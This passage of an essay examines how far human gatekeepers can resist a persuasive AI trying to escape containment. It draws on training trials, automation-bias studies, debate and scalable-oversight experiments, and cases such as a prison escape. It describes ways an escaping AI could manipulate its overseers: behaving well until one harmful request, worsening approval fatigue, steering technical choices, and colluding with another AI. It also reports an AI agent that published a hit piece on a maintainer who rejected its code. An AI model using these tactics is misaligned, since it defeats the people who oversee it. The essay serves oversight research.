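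A laboratory could copy this by showing the AI's requests to several people and making it easy for any of them to raise an alarm. A gatekeeper who talks to the AI alone has no colleague who might notice what they miss.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a follow-up by Lain and colleagues, notes that click rates fell after phishing training in some studies, stayed the same in others and rose in a few. The follow-up itself found small improvements, but training worked no better than an email warning employees of consequences if they failed again, so the benefit may have come from the reminder rather than from anything they learned. Ho and colleagues point out that several of the favourable studies had no untrained group for comparison. Without one, training can appear to work because the later fake emails were easier to spot.

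Training can also wear off. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people did better on security tests straight after a course but returned to their old level within four or five months, and in one case within one month. If gatekeeper training fades as phishing training does, an online course once a year may be too infrequent.

The trials are weaker evidence about intensive training for a few carefully chosen people. Hospital staff receive email all day and have patients to look after, while a gatekeeper's main task is to judge what the AI sends. The trials are a much better model for office workers who have to approve an AI agent's actions between other tasks.

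### Learning to detect lies

A gatekeeper might instead learn to recognise when the AI is lying. Most people start out poor at spotting lies. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged whether someone was lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Training makes people slightly better at telling lies from true statements. In 2016 Valerie Hauch and colleagues combined 30 controlled studies and found that it improved accuracy by about 0.33 standard deviations. Trained people became better at recognising lies. Their accuracy on true statements hardly improved, but it did not fall, so they had not simply grown more suspicious. Courses on what speakers say worked better than courses on their facial expressions, gestures or tone of voice.

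Content is the most useful clue to lying, and it is the only clue available to a gatekeeper who reads text. But these courses teach the signs of human lying, such as a story with few details. An AI can supply any number of details, and it may show no strain when it lies. Lie detection, like fact-checking, also does not protect against a one-sided choice of true facts.

### From a smaller shift to a refused release

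A measure that halves the average change in people's opinions does not necessarily halve the chance that a gatekeeper releases the AI. In the earlier example with invented numbers, individual shifts average 13 points with a standard deviation of 25, and about 30 gatekeepers in 1,000 move the 60 points needed for a release. A warning could halve the average shift in several ways:

- If it takes 6.5 points off everyone's shift, about 16 in 1,000 would still release the AI.
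- If it cuts each person's shift in half, only about one in 100,000 would.
- If it protects only people who would never have moved far, the number stays at 30 in 1,000.

The DISARM results look more like the first case than the second. The alerts reduced the average shift from 15.3 points to 3.3, but the standard deviation fell only from 25.0 to 22.6. Some people probably still moved a long way towards the AI's aim, although inconsistent use of the rating scale may explain part of the spread.

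Most of these trials also measured only one kind of mistake. The phishing studies counted how many people clicked on fake emails, but not how many ignored or deleted genuine ones, so an employee who never opened any email would have had a perfect score. Orchinik and Rand's participants talked only to an AI instructed to persuade them, so distrusting everything it said would have looked like success. To find out whether training improves a gatekeeper's judgement, researchers would have to mix good requests with harmful ones and count both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals.

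Perhaps the most important difference is that nobody in these trials was trying to defeat the training. The hospital sent the same emails to trained and untrained staff. AI Watchdog's chatbot manipulated people at the same points in the conversation whether or not they had been briefed. DISARM's AI even had instructions to back off when someone resisted.

An AI that was trying to get out could work out from the gatekeepers' answers what they had learned, and then avoid the techniques they recognised. It could also tell a gatekeeper that the training had made them too suspicious to judge a good request fairly, which would be hard to dismiss because it would sometimes be true.

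## Studies of people who supervise machines, including machines abler than they are

In most trials of warnings and training, the AI was always trying to mislead people. In practice, a gatekeeper's AI would be useful and right on most days, which makes an occasional bad request harder to notice. Psychologists have studied this situation for decades, because pilots, doctors and plant operators already supervise machines that seldom fail.

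### Trusting a machine that is usually right

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own evidence contradicts it. The European Union's AI Act names it as a danger for human overseers. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who sorted 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and made some of them wrong.

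| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience more than doubled accuracy when the suggestion was wrong but made little difference when it was right. But even the most experienced group, who could see the evidence themselves, misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion.

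*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that only people who learned about a model's mistakes stopped trusting it when it consistently misled them. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

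When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable model 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the model that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

Gatekeepers, like the people without feedback, will often not learn whether they judged correctly. If they approve code with a hidden flaw, nobody may discover it for months. Feedback can also mislead them when the AI has behaved well so far. In the first experiment, a model that had been right four times in a row could then persuade people of something false. An AI could exploit this by behaving well until the right moment to make its one harmful request.

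These participants knew little about the questions. In a preliminary test, students answered 47% correctly, slightly worse than guessing. True claims were easier to argue for than false ones only when participants started out confident of their answer, which is another reason to prefer gatekeepers with knowledge of their own.

People may also be content with an adviser that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI about everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. Some of the AIs had a secret instruction to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that people preferred that option roughly five- to eightfold. Yet in the financial decisions, 87% of participants called one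 version of the secretly instructed AI helpful and 79% called the other helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral AI. A laboratory would therefore learn little by asking its gatekeepers whether the AI had helped them.

### Lapses of attention and tired approvals

A gatekeeper who distrusts the AI can still miss a harmful request through inattention. Norman Mackworth studied this problem in the 1940s, after radar operators began missing signals during long watches. His participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps and reported the occasional double step, which came 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later half-hour of the two-hour session. Most of the decline in *vigilance*, or sustained attention, therefore happened early, so a gatekeeper may need a break well before the end of a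 shift.

People often miss rare events even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe's group suggested that when targets are rare, people can still tell images with a target from those without, but become more inclined to decide that nothing is there.

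The earlier example had the same 1% rate, with 10 harmful requests out of 1,000. A gatekeeper who catches 90% of harmful requests in a course where half the requests are harmful might therefore catch a much smaller share at work. A test of training should use a realistic proportion of harmful requests, although it would then need far more requests to include enough harmful ones to measure performance.

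*Approval fatigue* is the habit of agreeing to requests because there are so many of them. The closest well-measured case comes from medical software that interrupts doctors with reminders and warnings. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and by 10% with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

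Ancker and colleagues found no sign that general workload had the same effect, or that clinicians gradually tired of a newly introduced alert. The trouble seems to be too many prompts at once and too many repeated ones. The study was not an experiment, and complicated patients may both trigger more reminders and give doctors better reasons to ignore them. Still, dismissing a warning, like approving an agent's request, is tempting because it lets the person get on with their work. An office worker who approves an agent's commands all day sees the same kind of repetitive prompts that clinicians ignored. An AI that decides how often to ask could also deliberately make the problem worse.

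*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied people supervising an AI agent as it used websites with 16 kinds of deceptive design, such as a box already ticked to share the user's data. Supervisors could watch the agent, stop it and take over. The agent fell for fewer of these designs when supervised, but still fell for some. Supervising tired people mentally and narrowed their attention. The deception came from the websites, so the agent had no reason to hide anything from its supervisor.

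### Experts who adopt an agent's view

People usually assume that an expert who gives work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a test of this assumption in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (October 2026). The full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each spent about an hour analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had to estimate how much an advisory service helped the farms and recommend whether to expand or discontinue it.

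The analysis required four choices of method, each with two defensible options. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, participants chose:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms
- whether to assess all the member farms or only those enrolled in the service
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

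The recommendation itself was a fifth decision. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision, and participants did not know that the agent had been told to favour an option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

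Every participant's agent had a preference, so the comparison group for each decision is the participants whose agent preferred the other option. On the four choices of method, participants sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A summary line in Wright (2026), *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, gives this as 86% of participants, but it is the share of decisions. Wright also reports that participants who had already chosen a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

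The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). Yet 82% of the recommendations could be predicted from the coin flips alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one. The agent seems to have influenced the recommendation mostly through the earlier choices of method. An AI could influence a gatekeeper who is on guard against pleas for release in the same way, through technical decisions in which release never comes up.

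Few participants gave any sign of noticing. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Six of them guessed that the study was about AI's influence, according to Wright, but none suspected that the agent's views were random. A written record of a gatekeeper's reasons would therefore not show where those reasons came from.

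Both options were always defensible, which makes the result less alarming. Someone who has no strong view and hears a sensible argument loses nothing by accepting it, and Herdağdelen and colleagues can't tell whether the agent persuaded participants or whether participants just went along with it. Wright adds that experienced farmers might have been less willing to follow the agent than statisticians were. The trial was also small, and Anthropic registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

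Neither research experience nor general distrust of AI reliably protected participants, the Chinese technology site IT Home reports. This seems to conflict with the results for radiologists and with *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. In that study, participants who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid work, and experts more often worked more slowly so they could check what the agent had done. The results probably differ because those two tasks had wrong answers that an expert could find, while participants working with the cooperative's data had to choose between reasonable answers. An expert gatekeeper may catch an outright error and still let the AI make every judgement call.

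Ignoring the agent would have had drawbacks too. IT Home reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result, because the coin flips determined what the agent favoured, not who had an agent. But it shows why an organisation would be reluctant to tell its experts to work without AI.

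### Orders by telephone

An AI may also get its way by appearing to know better, as a doctor does with a nurse. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses would follow an order that seemed dangerous. An unfamiliar man telephoned 22 nurses on duty, introduced himself as a doctor, and asked each one to give a patient 20 milligrams of "Astroten". He said he would sign for it when he arrived. The drug was fake and harmless, but its label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules also forbade nurses to take such orders by telephone or give drugs the hospital had not approved.

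An observer had to stop 21 of the 22 nurses from giving the drug. Hofling and colleagues had also described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would refuse. People were as unreliable at predicting whether they would hold firm here as in the AI-box games.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 and got a very different result. The caller ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug nurses knew well, and the nurses could consult each other as they normally would. Only 2 of the 18 were prepared to give it.

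The fall in compliance from 95% to 11% is far too large to be chance, but the experiments can't show how much of it came from knowing the drug and how much from talking to colleagues. The caller in 1977 also used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, which should have made the order more convincing. And nurses may have become readier to question doctors over the 11 years. Still, a laboratory could copy both the knowledge and the consultation.

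They would help most with requests that the staff understand. Any nurse on the ward could recognise the danger of Valium. A new design from a superintelligence would be more like Astroten, because neither the gatekeeper nor a colleague would know whether it was safe. But the Astroten label stated a clear limit, and a gatekeeper can follow written limits without understanding the reasons for them. An AI also lacks a doctor's formal authority, unless it can persuade a manager to give the order.

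### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge who doesn't understand a request could get help from a second AI. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them. Each AI wins by exposing faults in the other's case, so the judge only has to recognise the faults the AIs point out, which should be easier than finding them. The method assumes that the truth is easier to defend against an able opponent than a lie is.

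Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for one answer. In most of these experiments, that answer is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. A gatekeeper who talks to a boxed AI alone is also in much the same position.

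The most encouraging results come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges were asked questions about science-fiction stories they could not read, and chose between two possible answers to each. The AIs could read the stories and quote from them, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers selected the 21 human judges from a group of 30 after a training period.

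| Judges | Correct without help | Correct with one AI adviser | Correct with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Weaker AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser. It made them more accurate when they heard two debaters, because the extra skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. A more persuasive AI is therefore not always more dangerous to the judge if an equally persuasive one is arguing against it.

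These judges did not have the story, though, and debate gave them quotations from it that they could trust. A gatekeeper may have all the documents and still not understand them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models instead of humans as judges and tried a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but where the judges had the same information as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

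Work from 2026 partly explains these mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people who already held opinions. They chose ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges in each group to start with a mistaken general belief. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

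Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who questioned a single adviser showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so even the judges who read a debate were far from reliable. The groups were small enough that chance could explain the nine-point gap between their final scores.

Judges who felt surer after reading a debate were more often right. Overall, 61.3% were correct, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A laboratory that acted only on these confident verdicts would refuse most requests, because only 27.6% of verdicts were that confident. One in four of the verdicts it acted on would still be wrong.

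Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. When they combined the judges' separate verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate added nothing. Gatekeepers should perhaps vote before they talk, although the nurses in 1977 seem to have benefited from talking. The nurses had useful knowledge to share, whereas Carro's judges were all new to the subject.

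Discussion among AI judges can lead them to abandon correct answers. In seven-member panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (16.5%) than an incorrect one (8.6%). When the panel mixed several models, they gave up incorrect answers more often (27.8%, compared with 11.1% for correct ones). This supports the earlier point that extra gatekeepers help only if they fail in different ways.

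Debate did not reliably help AI judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, one AI solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the judge checked much less once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people who rely on a second opinion may well check less too.

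Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This means their judgement improved and they didn't just become more suspicious. Most of the training trials did not provide evidence of such an improvement. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A gatekeeper might get most of the benefit of a debate from one independent critique of each request.

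But the critique has to be independent. Experimenters assign the debaters opposite sides or reward them for finding faults, but two AIs that were both trying to get out might cooperate to deceive the judge. Debaters can also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. This happened in a 2026 experiment, cited by Carro and colleagues, in which Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematical problems with a weaker AI as the judge, although the judge's accuracy also improved.

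### How oversight declines as the gap widens

All these experiments used AIs that were at most moderately abler than their judges. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate what happens as the gap grows. They treated oversight as a contest between a guard and an AI that tries to defeat it, and rated both sides with the *Elo* system used in chess. If the guard's rating at a particular game is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the guard's chance of winning is

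1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal ratings give the guard a 50% chance. An opponent 400 points ahead leaves it with 1 chance in 11, or about 9%.

Language models of different ability played both sides of four games. Engels and colleagues then worked out how skill at each game rose with a model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They assumed that skill stays flat below some minimum ability, rises in a straight line above it, and levels off once a player has mastered the game. General ability can therefore help one side more than the other.

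They also allowed the guard to work through intermediaries. In *nested* oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly more capable one, which checks a still more capable one, and so on. The smaller steps are easier, but every one has to succeed, so three steps with a 90% chance each give a 73% chance overall. For each game, the table shows the chance of success with the best number of steps when the final AI is 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability.

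| Game | What the guard must do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after hearing two AIs argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify, with other players, the secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate, though by far the highest of the four, is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by choosing at random. The chance of success generally fell further in all four games as the gap widened, though in debate it levelled off near 50%.

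These figures are extrapolated from curves, not measured in actual chains of oversight. No people took part, and the games are crude. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the fictional AI had escaped, so success depended on what that model judged plausible. The hidden functions in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans. Abler attackers did better at that game mainly because more of their programs worked, not because they hid the harmful part more skilfully. The 9% in the table is not an estimate of a human gatekeeper's chance of containing a superintelligence.

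The differences between the games are more informative than the exact percentages. In Debate and Wargames, more capable guards did better but more capable opponents did not, so a laboratory can gain a lot there by improving the guard. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the opponent more than it helped the guard, and approving an agent's code is more like that game than like a debate. Human guards also can't improve as fast as new models do, so AI intermediaries have to make up the difference, and someone has to trust each of them.

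The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

In the studies of doctors, nurses and analysts and in the experiments with debate, people judged more accurately when they had something the persuader did not control, such as the correct answers afterwards, a familiar drug, genuine quotations or an opponent with a reason to object. All of these become harder to provide as the gap in ability between the AI and its judge widens, because somebody has to know the correct answer, recognise the drug or match the AI in argument. Even with the quotations and an equally able opponent, the human judges in Khan's experiment chose the wrong answer about one time in eight, and they were judging AIs from 2023.

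## Case records of people who gave way and people who held

Most persuasion experiments last an hour or less, and giving in has no serious consequences. Prison escapes, frauds and false alarms provide evidence about people who had far more to lose and sometimes faced months of pressure. Each case proves that a particular kind of failure is possible and often shows how long it took, but the cases can't show how often people fail, because investigators and journalists study disasters and seldom record when a guard refused.

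### The 2015 escape from Clinton prison

In June 2015 two murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, escaped from the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. They had cut through the steel walls of their cells and a pipe beneath the prison. Joyce Mitchell, a civilian who supervised prisoners in the tailor shop, and Gene Palmer, a guard, had given them tools.

The state's Inspector General, Catherine Leahy Scott, published a 150-page report a year later. Her office conducted more than 175 interviews, including with Sweat and Mitchell, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Ten Years Later*. Few cases of a guard giving way have such a full record, although Sweat and Mitchell both had reasons to shift the blame.

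Over several months, Mitchell went from giving small gifts such as home baking to smuggling hacksaw blades. Virtanen (2016), in *Upstate prison escapees had plans to go to Mexico*, adds that she brought Matt a road atlas and telephoned about cabins to rent in Vermont. She also agreed to drive the getaway car, but panicked on the night and didn't turn up. The prisoners escaped anyway, because they already had everything they needed to get out. An AI that had already obtained several small permissions might not need the gatekeeper's final consent either.

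Palmer accepted paintings from Matt and did him favours in return. Prison Legal News reports that prosecutors charged him with smuggling in tools that Mitchell had supplied and hidden in frozen meat. Palmer said he had not known what was inside. If that is true, he agreed only to deliver food without checking it, and nobody had to persuade him to help with an escape.

Neither employee was new to prisoners, and Palmer had worked as a guard for more than 25 years. American prisons have long taught staff about this kind of manipulation. In *Games Criminals Play*, a 1981 book that many prisons have used in training, Bud Allen and Diana Bosta describe how a prisoner picks out an obliging employee, asks for something trivial, and later uses that small breach of the rules to demand a bigger one. Mitchell's case follows this pattern closely, but it doesn't prove that such training is useless, because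 nobody knows how many employees have recognised the first request and refused it.

The prison also had rules that could have stopped the escape even after Mitchell and Palmer had given way. WRVO (2016) reports that staff were supposed to search employees' belongings routinely but did not, which allowed Mitchell to bring in tools. AP lists other lapses Scott found, including careless night counts, inadequate cell searches and poor supervision of civilian employees. The prison had received a complaint the year before the escape that Mitchell was too close to Sweat. It moved him out of her workshop, but she kept her job and went on working with Matt.

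Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell working on the escape route, according to Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break*. If each night's checks had an independent 5% chance of revealing his absence, he would have had only about a 1% chance of going unnoticed on all 85 nights (0.95⁸⁵). Evidently the checks were even less likely than that to catch him, or they all failed for the same reason. Scott blamed chronic complacency, which would have affected every night's count. Complacency comes easily after a long clean record, and state officials claimed that nobody had ever escaped from the prison before.

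### Orders from a false policeman

The prisoners at Clinton had months to win over the staff. A series of hoax calls to American restaurants and shops shows that a stranger can sometimes get terrible results within hours, using only words. The caller usually claimed to be a police officer investigating a theft. He told the manager to take an employee into a back room and search them, then made progressively worse demands. Lawrence Journal-World's *Strip-search hoax creates headaches for restaurants* reports that he sometimes posed as a company official instead.

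The last major case took place at a McDonald's in Kentucky in April 2004. An assistant manager detained an 18-year-old employee and strip-searched her on the caller's orders. When the manager had to return to the counter, the caller told her to find someone she trusted to take over. She first asked a cook, who refused to take part but did nothing to stop it. She then called in her fiancé, who obeyed the caller for about two hours and sexually assaulted the employee.

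The ordeal ended after three and a half hours, when a maintenance worker also refused to obey. His refusal made the manager suspicious enough to phone her own boss, whom the caller had claimed to have on another line. ABC News' *Strip-Search Case Closed?* recounts that the boss had been asleep. The manager then realised that the caller had deceived her, which she would have discovered if she had phoned her boss at the start.

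A second person therefore did not guarantee safety. The fiancé did as he was told, and the cook refused but didn't report what he had seen, so his refusal didn't stop the abuse. In two of the earlier hoaxes, the abuse stopped when a colleague happened to walk in. These colleagues had not spent the previous hour agreeing to smaller demands, which may have made it easier to see what was wrong.

McDonald's said in a statement in ABC News' *McDonald's Response* that it had warned managers about hoax calls several times before 2004. Its operations manual already said staff should "under no circumstances" search anyone, and told them to try to get the caller's name and telephone number. The employee's lawyers disputed that the company had warned its staff effectively, and a jury awarded her $6.1 million, as ABA Journal's *$6.1 M Award in McDonald's Strip Search* reports. A written rule is little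 use if staff haven't read it, or if a caller posing as a police officer persuades them to make an exception.

Investigators learned of more than 70 calls in 30 states over about ten years. We can't work out from this what share of managers obeyed, because those who hung up had little reason to report the call. If 70 managers obeyed, that would be most of them if 100 took a call, but only one in a hundred if 7,000 did. The caller could do great harm in either case, because he could keep dialling until someone believed him.

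### Two-person control and reliability screening

The American military has guarded its nuclear weapons since the early 1960s on the assumption that any one person might fail. Its two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon or its critical controls. Both people must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

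The people who do this work also have to pass reliability screening. The military checks their background and medical records, interviews them, and monitors them for as long as they hold the job. Supervisors and colleagues have to report signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, debt or a change in mood. A commander can take someone off duty on suspicion alone.

The physician Herbert Abrams examined the results for the late 1970s, when the programme covered almost 120,000 people. Each year the military removed around 5,000 of them, or roughly 4%, for reasons that included drug use, alcohol and poor discipline. All of them had passed the initial screening, so either they had changed since then or the screening had missed their problems. Very few would have misused a weapon, so the military accepted many mistaken removals to lower a small risk.

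The system has had serious lapses:

- In 2007 airmen in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber by mistake, and a crew flew them to Louisiana. Several teams should have checked the missiles, yet nobody noticed the warheads for about 36 hours.
- In 2014 the Air Force found that dozens of missile launch officers in Montana had cheated on their proficiency tests or had known of the cheating.
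- In 2016 it discovered that airmen who guarded missiles in Wyoming had been taking LSD when off duty, and it later disciplined 14 people.

In the first two cases, adding people achieved little because they all had the same bad habits. Each team that handled the cruise missiles could assume that another had done the check, and the officers in Montana helped one another cheat. A two-person rule also fails if both people want to do what it is meant to prevent. In 1984 two bodyguards of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, arranged to be on duty together and killed her. In their guide to insider threats, Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan cite the assassination as a warning against relying on loyalty checks.

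As far as anyone knows, no American has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authority, but this is weaker evidence for the two-person rule and the screening than it sounds. If the chance of such a launch were 1% a year, more than half of all 60-year periods would still pass without one. Even at 5% a year, about one in 20 would. Coded locks on the weapons have also helped to prevent misuse, so the record isn't due only to the rule and the screening. Nobody knows how many people would have tried if the rules had been looser.

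The rules were also meant to stop a single angry, bribed or mentally ill officer from acting alone. They make this unlikely, since two officers will seldom break down on the same night, but they do much less against a persuader who can talk to both. The two-person rule also doesn't cover the American president, who can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. An adviser who convinced the president would not have to persuade the officers with the keys, because they would be following a valid order.

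### Petrov and the satellite warning

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of someone who refused to believe a machine. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when the computers indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov had only minutes to report to his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even.

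He doubted the warning because he expected an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. Ground radar, which would have needed several more minutes to pick up real missiles, later showed nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

Petrov's instructions were to report what the computers showed. But he was trained as an engineer, knew how the system worked and could imagine it failing. He believed that a colleague with a purely military education would have passed the warning on. A gatekeeper trained to obey strictly might have done worse in his place.

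Petrov also had an advantage over a gatekeeper, because the satellites were wrong by accident and nobody was trying to overcome his doubts. An intelligent opponent who knew that he would dismiss five missiles could have shown him 500. Historians disagree about how close the world came to war, since Petrov had no power to launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. The case shows that a person can withhold belief under extreme pressure, but we don't know how many other officers would have done so.

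### People moved by chatbots

The chatbots in the first well-known cases had no instructions to persuade anyone. In 2021 Google asked Blake Lemoine, one of its engineers, to test whether its unreleased chatbot LaMDA used hateful or discriminatory language. Over months of conversation he came to believe that LaMDA was a person. In 2022 he told Google's executives this, found LaMDA a lawyer, and went to the *Washington Post* after the company rejected his claim. Google fired him that July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

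Lemoine came to see LaMDA, the system he was testing, as someone whose interests he should defend against his employer. He said he had reached this view as a priest, not as a scientist, so a test of his technical knowledge would not have predicted it. Colleagues who disagreed did not change his mind. He did not release LaMDA, and no one has shown that he could have.

Google's reply to Lemoine gives a rough idea of how many people did not react as he did, which case records usually lack. The company said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. Others may have kept similar thoughts to themselves. Even so, one person in several hundred is a low rate for an early chatbot that was not trying to recruit anyone, though it would be too high for a laboratory where any one of several hundred employees could release an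 AI.

In January 2023 an engineer who writes as blaked published *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI* on LessWrong, describing a much faster change. He understood how language models work and had looked down on people who were taken in by them. Within several days of talking to a chatbot character, he had fallen in love with it and was debating with it whether confining it was ethical. He wrote that if it had been a real general intelligence, he might have been unable to stop himself from letting it out. He never faced that choice, so this is only his guess.

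In a few cases people have acted on their conversations with a chatbot. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion, which responded approvingly when he told it he was an assassin. But he was mentally ill at the time. He had also begun planning before he started using the chatbot, so it seems to have encouraged an intention he already had.

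Psychiatrists have since described patients whose delusions developed during long conversations with chatbots. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues published the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot assured her she was not crazy. She recovered in hospital and later relapsed. She had also been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis, so the chatbot may have been one of several causes.

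OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of roughly 800 million people. The figure doesn't show how many of them became ill because of the chatbot, since many would have been ill anyway.

Most of these chatbots did harm by agreeing with people, whereas a gatekeeper's AI would have to change the mind of someone paid to disagree. The cases still suggest that an employer should look out for bereavement, lack of sleep and long hours alone with the system, which could affect a gatekeeper too. The military's continuous screening is meant to catch changes of this kind.

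### Software maintainers under pressure

AI agents have recently put pressure on real gatekeepers. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source software project, but a *maintainer*, often an unpaid volunteer, decides whether to accept it. In a popular project, that decision can affect millions of computers.

Scott Shambaugh is a maintainer of matplotlib, a plotting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent responded by researching him online and publishing an article that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, as he recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He didn't back down. He thought it more than likely that no human had told the agent to attack him, but Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* criticises such accounts as too credulous.

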